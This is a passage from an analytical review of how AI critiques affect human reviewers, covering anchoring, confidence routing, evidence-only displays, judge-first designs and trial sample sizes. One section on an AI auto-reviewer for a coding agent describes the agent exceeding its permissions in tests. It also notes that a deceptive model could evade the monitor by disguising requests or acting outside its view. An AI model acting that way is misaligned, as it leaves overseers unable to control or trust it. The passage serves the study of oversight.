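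Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had four people assess ChatGPT-5.1's critique of one borderline submission by recording where they agreed, where they disagreed and what it had left out. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, but apparently only two consulted the manuscript, and someone who hasn't read a paper will struggle to notice what a critique of it omits. Their not consulting it may be a sign of anchoring, in which people's judgments shift towards the first one they see, but the trial had no comparison group and is far too small to establish that. It also doesn't show whether AI reviews would help people decide if a paper is good, because nobody used the critique to make that decision.

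### When a model acts on the critique

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) used human critics instead of an AI critic. A model drafted a detailed caption for a video, a trained person critiqued it, and the model used the critique to revise the caption. The researchers also trained models on these critiques. In ablation tests, which change one ingredient at a time, they found that results depended on whether the critiques were accurate and complete and explained how to fix the problem.

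Omissions and inaccuracies in a critique harm a revision in different ways. Suppose a draft caption describes a slightly shaky camera as static. If the critique omits this error, it remains in the caption. If the critique also marks a correct detail as wrong, the model may replace that detail with a false one, adding a new error. If the critique correctly marks the camera description as wrong but doesn't explain why, the model has to guess the correction.

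False critiques are likely to do more damage when a model revises its work as instructed than when a person decides, because the model may accept nearly everything, while a person can reject a false critique. Cen and colleagues reduced this danger by having people check the revised caption and correct their critique until the caption was accurate. The ablation results show that a model needs good critiques, but they don't measure how much a false or incomplete critique would mislead a person.

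### What did the successful cases have in common?

Assistance seems to have helped most when people already had the evidence and the AI showed them where to look. Contractors could compare a critique with the passage it concerned. In Xu and colleagues' study, suggestions raised individual accuracy on questions about long stories from 35% to 54%, though there were only 16 such questions. Workers who had to look up the evidence gained less. On 20 fact-finding questions, individual accuracy rose from 32% to 37%, while majority-vote accuracy fell from 45% to 30%.

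Saunders and colleagues found that highlighting quotations relevant to each critique saved contractors a little under a minute per summary, without changing the number of flaws they found. Highlighting any wording that the critique and the passage shared, which needs no AI, saved almost as much time.

The gains were also clearer when people had to list flaws than when they had to reach a verdict. OpenAI's researchers first tried using critiques to help contractors choose the better of two summaries, treating the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made a contractor's choices significantly more accurate, but model-written ones produced only a small improvement that could have been chance. The researchers abandoned the experiment because measuring the effect would have taken too much work.

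In a later test of CriticGPT on competition programs, AI critiques also did not make people significantly better at choosing the correct solution. A longer list of flaws helps someone fix the work, but it doesn't necessarily help them decide whether to accept it. Human critiques did improve people's choices between summaries, so the problem in 2022 was probably the quality of the model's critiques rather than the use of critiques for that kind of decision.

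## Which ways of bringing in the critic help when it is right and do little harm when it is wrong?

A team that can't make its critic more accurate can still choose which items people judge, how much of the critic's work they see, and when they see it. Jain and colleagues tested the first two choices in their fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind. They used the same AI throughout, so differences between AIs could not explain the results.

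### Sending people the doubtful items

To judge whether a sentence by Gemini was accurate, the AI fact-checker split it into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But the AI did much worse when its confidence was low, while people's accuracy fell less. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or below, it was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time.

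Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' vote on those 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638, where it was right about 92.4% of the time. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the sentences:

0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%

That is 1.6 points better than the AI alone. When raters also saw the evidence the AI had found, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

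This kind of routing needs a confidence score that tracks accuracy, and people who do better than the AI where the score is low. Either condition may fail, and on the more varied tasks that Xu and colleagues tried, the best rule barely beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

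The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be entirely due to the evidence. Some of the raters who saw it had practised in earlier rounds. They also completed about 15 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the unassisted round, although that round included easier sentences. In a later round, practised raters with no help reached 90.3% under the same routing.

### Evidence without a verdict

A fairer test of the evidence comes from ten smaller parallel experiments, each with about 72 different people. One group worked without the AI's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

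| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. The reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The quotations helped less when it was right but showed no sign of doing harm when it was wrong. The AI copied them word for word from web pages, so they could still be useful when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

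Another group saw a debate in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it wasn't. The debate made no significant difference to raters' accuracy, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. Raters may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as any other form of help and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

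Neither warnings nor bonuses solved the problem with verdicts. The display told raters that the AI's verdicts could be wrong. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong.

Whether to show a verdict should depend on how often it is right. If the rates in the table held for other mixes of right and wrong verdicts, raters who saw everything would be more accurate than raters who saw only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI's verdict alone would be more accurate than either group. Judged on accuracy alone, showing people the verdict would therefore be the best choice only between about 74% and 76%. Jain and colleagues tried fuller help at higher confidence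 levels and found no gain, probably because the AI was already better there than the people it was helping.

The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. Evidence was the only one of nine forms of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but across nine comparisons the chance of at least one such difference could be nearly one in five. The experiment could also have missed a drop of several points in accuracy where the AI was wrong. Raters with evidence took considerably longer per sentence, so part of the gain may have come from the extra time.

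A code critic could work similarly. For the "/safedir" bug, it could show the reviewer that a path beginning with "/safedir2" passes the test and let them decide whether that matters. But this approach may suit fact-checking unusually well, because a quotation often settles the question.

### When raters get better

In the later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, both at this task and at other teams' fact-checking tasks. Without help, individual raters got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a detectable difference to their accuracy. Raters who saw the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, got 70.0% right, significantly fewer than raters with no help.

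Less practised raters had also scored about 70% when shown the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The later group was better at the task but seems to have made little use of that skill after seeing the AI's conclusions. The mammography software that hindered the best readers had a similar effect.

The differences were small for the system as a whole. With routing and majority votes, its accuracy was 90.3% with no help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output. Still, a team that adopted the full output to help beginners would have made its experienced raters slightly worse.

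### Arguments for and against

Another way to withhold a verdict is to give people arguments on several sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried this with 450 people who reported illegal content in a simulated social-media feed. Each person saw twelve posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose the legal provision each illegal post violated. One group of 150 saw a recommended provision with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against various provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

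| | Recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The small loss in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance. Even if it is real, arguments improve overall accuracy as long as the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. Arguments helped most when the AI's mistake was plausible, such as pointing to a closely related provision. People were more likely to notice without arguments when the AI pointed to an irrelevant one.

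This is compatible with the failure of debate in the fact-checking experiments, because the comparisons are different. Debate was no better than no help, while Sekwenz and colleagues compared arguments with a recommendation. In the fact-checking data, debate also beat a recommendation on the cases the AI got wrong. Raters who saw a debate did about as well on those cases as unaided raters, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much worse. Balanced arguments therefore seem to prevent much of the harm that a wrong recommendation does. It is less clear whether they make people more accurate than they would be alone, because the accuracy analyses for illegal content cover only the two groups with AI help.

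The design may also have made the AI's errors easier to resist in the group that saw arguments. The wrong provision came with the strongest supporting arguments, while many alternatives had only weak or placeholder text, which people might have found suspicious. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of help causes false alarms.

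A critique is a one-sided argument, so a team could ask a model for the best reply to each one. If a critique objects that a function fails on an empty list, the reply might be that the only code calling it checks for empty lists first. Suppose that, with these replies, the reviewer in the running example adopts 10% of the strong critic's false critiques instead of 20%, and 85% of its correct ones instead of 90%. The reviewer would then catch about 84 flaws instead of 85, and would wrongly block 62 sound items instead of 79. But the replies would take extra time to read and could also be wrong.

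### More confident but no more accurate

Making a critic's output easier to check doesn't necessarily make people better at checking it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people who judged answers from an AI agent that searches the web. The agent's log of actions and screenshots was long and tedious, so the researchers designed a new display. It listed what the question required, marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked all of these to the relevant parts of the log.

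Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the plain log for four and the new display for the other four. Accuracy was 72.9% with the log and 77.1% with the display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the log.

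People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the display, compared with 271 with the log. The higher confidence may have come partly from the green ticks, which repeated the agent's own assessment of its work, so people saw a tick even if the agent had wrongly concluded that it met a requirement.

In an earlier test of three designs, people caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Both tests had only twelve participants, and the earlier one didn't balance the tasks across designs, so the exact percentages mean little. But the participants' explanations fit the fact-checking results, in which the AI's reasoning and verdicts together misled raters but its quotations didn't.

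### Judging first and seeing the critic afterwards

Showing reviewers the critic's output only after they have recorded a judgement is one way to keep them from searching less, or from dropping a doubt because the critic raised none. In the running example, the reviewer would have caught 60 flaws before reading the first critique. Even a useless critic could reduce that number only if the reviewer withdrew some objections, or had searched carelessly because they knew help was coming.

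The drawback is that people rarely change a judgement they have already made, as with the experts who scored teaching videos. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, while the other eight made a provisional diagnosis first. Those eight then changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. They seem to have adopted only about one in ten of the AI's flags for findings they hadn't reported, although about half of the AI's flags overall were correct.

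On the findings that experts were most likely to agree on, radiologists who saw the AI's output first were 96% accurate when the AI was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong. Those who judged first were 94% accurate when it was right and 66% accurate when it was wrong. With so few radiologists, these differences between the groups could be due to chance. Over all findings, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%.

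*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found a similar trade-off in a larger experiment. The part analysed covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

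| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Delaying the AI prevented nearly half of the harm from its mistakes, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. The figures imply that people lost about 5 points on the meals the AI got right, which were three times as common as the ones it got wrong. The three ways of delaying it didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than just waiting. People also tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the design they were using, which is a reason not to choose a design by asking reviewers which they prefer.

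Whether the reviewer should see the critiques before or after judging depends on whether they would miss more flaws by searching less or by rejecting correct critiques. Suppose that seeing the strong critic's critiques first cuts the reviewer's own hit rate from 60% to 33%. They would then catch 75 flaws in total, as worked out earlier. They would catch more by judging first only if they adopted more than about 54% of the critic's correct critiques. If they adopted only 10%, as the radiologists seem to have done with the AI's flags, they would catch about 63. With the weak critic, the same drop in hit rate leaves the total at 60, so judging first is better even if the reviewer adopts very few critiques.

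Reviewers might accept critiques more often than the radiologists accepted flags, because it is easier to accept a point you hadn't considered than to reverse a decision. A radiologist who hasn't reported a finding has usually looked for it and decided it isn't there, whereas a programmer may never have thought of the bug that a critique describes.

Judging first also helps when several people review the same work. The radiologists who judged first agreed with one another somewhat less than those who saw the AI immediately. If two engineers each search before seeing the critic, the second is more likely to find something the first missed.

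### How much time does judging first take?

The radiologists who judged first spent about as long on each image as the others (averages of 189 and 191 seconds), but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Time pressure may change this. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry were significantly faster when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own decision than when they saw it afterward.

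Time pressure can also change whether people do better with AI from the start or after beginning alone. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. People who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when they had ten minutes, but worse ones when they had thirty. With thirty minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents. Writing an essay isn't the same as searching for flaws, but both require close reading.

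In the running example, judging first doesn't make the one-hour review any longer. The reviewer could search for 45 minutes and then spend 15 checking three critiques. Some of the flaws they find will be ones the critic also found, but that overlap also occurs when the critic comes first and the reviewer searches properly. If the reviewer has only ten minutes for a large change, starting with the critic's best critiques probably makes more sense, because such a short unaided search would find little.

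### Letting the critic decide what people see

In the routing experiment, nobody checked the AI's verdicts on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, and about 125 of those verdicts were wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, and these unchecked mistakes made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Even if raters had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been no higher than about 93.5%.

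Replacing the AI's verdicts with people's on the rest would have lowered accuracy, because people did worse than the AI where it was confident. But people might still have caught some of the 125 errors if they had checked the AI's work. A confidence score based on repeated attempts also can't identify every error, because it measures only how consistent the AI's answers are. In Zietsman's experiments, Claude gave the wrong aircraft fuel rule in all five of its reviews. A model that makes the same mistake every time will get a high confidence score, so routing by confidence won't send that mistake to people.

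Using a critic as a filter is reasonable when the flaws it misses do little harm compared with the work of finding them. The strong critic passes 750 of the 1,000 items, including 30 with flaws. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the critic's, a reviewer who read all 750 would catch 18 of those flaws, or one for every 42 items. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the reviewer would catch about 7, or one for every 107 items. With the weak critic and independent misses, the reviewer would find one flaw for every 23 items the critic passed, so skipping those items would be much harder to justify. If only 1% of items were flawed and misses were independent, the reviewer would have to read about 440 of the items the strong critic passed to find one flaw.

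The alternative to a filter may also be careless human checking. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe such a case with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which needs permission for actions outside a restricted workspace. When users had to approve these actions themselves, some approved actions they didn't understand, and others switched off the restrictions to avoid interruptions. OpenAI now offers a mode in which a second AI agent decides whether to approve the actions.

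In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. The second agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so three cases reached the user. In tests with constructed examples, the second agent stopped about 90% of actions in which Codex went further than it should have. It may well do better than a tired person who approves everything, though Trębacz and colleagues don't report how many of the same examples people would have stopped.

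We can't infer much about safety from the 99% approval rate, which could be this high either because nearly all the requests were harmless or because the second agent missed most of the harmful ones. It never reviewed the other 9,280 actions, which took place inside the workspace. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or act where the second agent doesn't look. The user would then have no reason to suspect anything, because they see only the refusals that Codex can't work around.

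## How can a team find out whether its critic is helping?

A team can give the critic to some reviewers but not others, then compare their decisions on work whose flaws the team already knows. Radiology has a well-developed version of this test. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, generally recommends comparing people who read the images with the software to people who read them without it.

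### A trial with three groups

The team collects flawed and sound items and randomly assigns reviewers to three groups. One group works without the critic, one sees the critiques from the start, and one makes an initial judgement before seeing them. Everyone gets the same total time per item, including time spent reading critiques. Reviewers record how long they took, whether they would block the item, and why. Their reasons matter because a reviewer can miss the real bug in a flawed program and still block it over an imaginary one.

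The team should run the critic on every item beforehand and save the output, even when the reviewer won't see it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, likewise assume the AI's recommendation is available for every case, whether or not the decision-maker sees it. The team can then split the results by whether the critic was right, wrong or silent, and see how unaided reviewers did on the same items.

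The FDA warns that readers who judge first, knowing that help is coming, may report too little in their first judgement, which makes the help look better than it is. It suggests ending a random share of cases after the first judgement, and telling readers which ones only after they have committed to that judgement. The group that works alone provides another check for this bias.

Splitting the results by reviewer can also reveal harm that doesn't show in the average, as it did in the mammography trial that Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed. With the software, the six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers, while the other 44 found only 1.6 points more of the easier ones. Povyakalo and colleagues chose these groups after looking at the data, so a new trial should define its groups in advance.

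### Estimating the reviewer's hit rate, a and b

Suppose a team tests the weak critic from the running example, and each group judges 400 flawed and 700 sound items. The table gives invented results. For flawed items, it counts only objections that name the real flaw.

| Items in each group | Objections, working alone | Objections, critic from the start | Objections, judging first (before → after critic) |
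|---|---|---|---|
| 180 flawed, critic names the flaw | 108 | 169 | 90 → 153 |
| 220 flawed, critic silent | 132 | 88 | 110 → 110 |
| 140 sound, false critique | 7 | 34 | 7 → 20 |
| 560 sound, critic silent | 28 | 28 | 28 → 28 |
| Final hit rate | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| Final false alarm rate | 5.0% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

A team can measure how well reviewers search when they have the critic by looking at the flaws it did not flag. Reviewers who saw the critic from the start found 88 of those 220 flaws, so their own hit rate, h*, is 40%. Unaided reviewers found 60% of the same flaws. The difference reflects both complacency and the time spent on critiques. Reviewers who judged before seeing the critiques also had less time to search, and they found 50%.

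For the group that judged first, reviewers' changed decisions give the acceptance rates a and b directly. These reviewers had missed 90 flaws that the critic named, and they accepted 63 of those critiques, so a is 0.70. They had passed 133 sound items that drew a false critique, and they blocked 13 of those items after seeing it, so b is about 0.10. These rates are the most useful because they cover only items on which the critic could still change the decision.

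For the group that saw the critic from the start, the team has to subtract what reviewers would have found themselves:

a = 1 − (1 − hit rate where the critic is right) / (1 − h*) = 1 − (1 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90

The same calculation on sound items gives b as about 0.20. The calculation assumes that people search items with a critique as carelessly as items without one. If they still found 60% of the flaws in items with a critique, a would be about 0.85.

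In this example, the overall hit rate rose by about 4 points with the critic from the start, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2 or 3 points to a gain of 11. A team that looked only at the overall rate would have missed a much clearer fall of 20 points, with an interval from 11 to 29, on the flaws the critic didn't flag.

### Keep, retune or remove?

The critic is worth keeping if:

p × rise in hit rate × M > (1 − p) × rise in false alarm rate × B

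Here p must be the base rate in the team's ordinary work, since a trial usually contains far more flaws. At a base rate of 10%, showing the critic from the start catches about 4 more flaws per thousand items than using no critic, but adds 35 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least about 8 times as bad as a false alarm. Having reviewers judge first catches about 6 more flaws than using no critic and adds 17 false alarms, so a miss needs to be only about 3 times as bad. A team that thinks a miss is 5 times as bad should therefore have reviewers judge first. At a base rate of 1%, even judging first is worth using only if a miss is at least about 32 times as bad, and the team would probably do better to remove the critic.

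The earlier formulas are useful for predicting what a change would do. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the critic's hit rate from 45% to 35% and its false alarm rate from 20% to 10%, and fewer critiques leave reviewers enough time to find 54% of flaws themselves instead of 50%. If a and b stay the same in the group that judges first:

hit rate = 1 − 0.46 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.70) ≈ 65%

false alarm rate = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.10) ≈ 6%

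The reviewers would catch almost as many flaws as before, with about eight fewer false alarms per thousand items. The team would still need to test the new setting, because people may treat a critic differently when it objects less often.

### How many items does the trial need?

A standard formula gives the number of items each group needs in order to tell a rate r₁ from a rate r₂, where r̄ is the average of the two:

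n = [1.96 × √(2r̄(1 − r̄)) + 0.84 × √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂))]² / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For hit rates of 60% and 70%:

n = [1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671]² / 0.01 ≈ 356 flawed items in each group

| Change to detect | Items needed in each group |
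|---|---|
| Hit rate rises from 60% to 85% | 49 flawed |
| Hit rate rises from 60% to 70% | 356 flawed |
| Hit rate falls from 60% to 55% | about 1,530 flawed |
| False alarm rate rises from 5% to 9% | about 640 sound |

A small trial can therefore confirm that an excellent critic is excellent, but it takes a large one to rule out a modest harm.

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but one reviewer's judgements tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer judges m flawed items, the team should multiply the total by the design effect:

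design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. With ten flawed items per reviewer and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45, so each group needs about 516 flawed items and 52 reviewers. The plan for a trial of infection-control training in Yemen, *Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, uses the same two steps. Allowing for clustering within hospitals raises its requirement from 93 to 163 nurses per group.

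A team needs fewer reviewers if each one works under every condition, because differences between reviewers then largely cancel out. If reviewers see the same items twice, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the items.

Results from the same item are also clustered, even when different runs produce them. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, one version of an AI reviewer found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another found it in 14, but the 24 runs were three repeats of the same eight cases. Treating the runs as independent gave p = 0.017, and treating the case as the unit raised p to 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Showing ten programs to fifty people has the same weakness, because it produces 500 judgements but tests only ten programs.

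### Why published studies rarely find a modest harm

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment with 29 developers, those in each condition had roughly 96 opportunities in total to find an injected issue. Even if all of those were independent, an experiment of that size would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of issues found.

Many studies of how people work with AI are small. *It makes you think* (2025), which tested AI-written prompts meant to encourage critical thinking, had 12 people in each condition, which by its own calculation gave it only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants in user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

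Small studies also mislead when they find an effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most human evaluations in language research use too few items or raters. It warns that significant results from such studies tend to exaggerate the true effect or even get its direction wrong. Suppose a critic lowers the hit rate from 60% to 55%, and each group in a trial judges 100 flawed items. Only about one such trial in nine would detect the harm, and those that did would report a fall of about 14 points or more.

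A team that wants evidence of safety should decide beforehand how large a loss it could tolerate, then check whether the trial rules out anything worse. Shen and colleagues used this method to test whether an AI reviewer was nearly as good at medium effort as at high effort. They allowed the medium-effort reviewer to accept up to 15 percentage points more of the wrong changes. A margin that wide would not help a team detect a loss of 5 points.

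### Planted flaws, natural flaws and expert-marked datasets

A team that plants flaws knows exactly what reviewers should find, but planted flaws may differ from those in real work. Natural flaws are more realistic, but the team knows only about those that someone or something has found, so the hardest are missing. Using both and reporting the results separately seems best. Flaws discovered only after release are especially useful because the original reviewers missed them. The FDA accepts tests with added difficult cases but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them, which is how CriticGPT's planted bugs were chosen.

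Datasets in which experts have marked the errors can save some of this work. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides sound and flawed solutions in fields including medicine, mathematics, science and programming, with notes on what is wrong in most of the flawed ones. The notes let a team check whether a critic names the real error or merely rejects the answer. On difficult medical questions, the best model named the marked error in 80% of flawed answers, compared with 34% for one clinician. When an argument reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons, the best model identified the problem only 40% of the time, and the human baseline was 26%.

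These datasets are better for comparing critics than for predicting how much a critic will help a particular team. Models or experts deliberately wrote many of the flaws, and an AI model decided whether a critic's description matched the expert's. The best models also match or beat the human baseline on most of the datasets, so a critic may look stronger on these datasets than on a large private codebase.

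The answer key can be wrong too. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 of their labels and changed 11. Eight code changes labeled wrong turned out to be acceptable, and three labeled correct turned out to be wrong. They checked every label because rechecking just the ones the AI reviewer disputed could only have made the reviewer look better. The people who settle the answers should not also be reviewers in the trial, and they should avoid using the critic to decide.

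The mix of items also affects how people behave. In the invented trial, 36% of items are flawed and 56% of the weak critic's critiques are correct, compared with 20% in the running example. Reviewers may therefore search harder than usual and trust the critic more. Mixing some test items into ordinary work would show how far the results carry over.

Flaws need to be counted separately by severity, because catching ten more typos doesn't make up for missing a security hole. The team can use a separate value of M for each class of flaw, though a trial will rarely contain enough severe flaws to measure their hit rate precisely. The critic's own severity labels can't replace this count. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the categories assigned by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, are not validated measures of correctness or severity.

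### Measures that look like evidence

Many teams already track how often people act on the critic's comments, but that rate depends partly on how the comments are presented. Cynthia and colleagues found that including a suggested code change was the strongest predictor of whether developers resolved an AI comment. A critic could therefore raise its rate by attaching fixes, without finding any more bugs. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) also acknowledges that its yes-or-no measure of whether developers addressed a comment doesn't capture how much the change mattered.

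People can also follow advice more often without making better decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a trial in Wisconsin in which a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge couldn't, but the judge's error rate didn't improve.

Positive reactions also don't show what the critic missed, because people can react only to the comments it made. Preference ratings compare one critique with another, so they can favour one that looks thorough but doesn't change the reviewer's decision.

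A higher hit rate can mislead a team that doesn't also count false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 32.2% of readings without software and 42.1% with it. But they also recalled more women without cancer, 23.9% instead of 16.9%. Their ability to distinguish women with cancer from those without, measured by d′, barely changed, from about 0.50 to 0.51. They could have found about as many extra cancers without the software by recalling women more readily.

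The set of known flaws may also be biased towards the critic. Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known problems their reviewer found at different computing budgets. An earlier AI reviewer had reported these problems, and people had confirmed them. They point out that such a test can't be used to judge new findings. It also leaves out any problems the earlier model missed, and a related model may well miss the same ones.

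Precision has the opposite weakness. As *We Fixed the Scorer First* explains, a critic can become more precise by discarding doubtful findings, and the real flaws among them never appear in the report. A team can look for those flaws by checking a random sample of what its critic discards.

### Repeating the trial

A result applies only to the critic, settings and reviewers that were tested. When Shen and colleagues raised Claude Opus 5.5 from low to high effort, the share of wrong code changes it accepted fell from 67% to 45%. Reviewers can change too, as the fact-checkers did when they improved with practice.

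If only the display has changed, the FDA suggests that new readers may be able to judge the old cases. If the developers have retrained the software, the FDA encourages using new cases, because repeated testing on the same cases can tune a system to them. It also recommends limiting how often a case is reused and keeping the cases away from the developers.

Between trials, a team can withhold the critic from a small random share of ordinary work. Blocked items are never released, so the team may not learn whether they were really flawed, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment still makes it possible to compare error rates. In the running example, the human alone releases 895 of every 1,000 items, 40 of which turn out to be flawed. With the strong critic, the human releases 836, of which 15 are flawed, so the critic has prevented 25 misses. The number of sound items released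 also falls from 855 to 821. Since both groups started with about the same number of sound items, the critic must have caused about 34 extra false alarms. The team can work this out without inspecting any blocked items, provided that flaws in released work eventually come to light.
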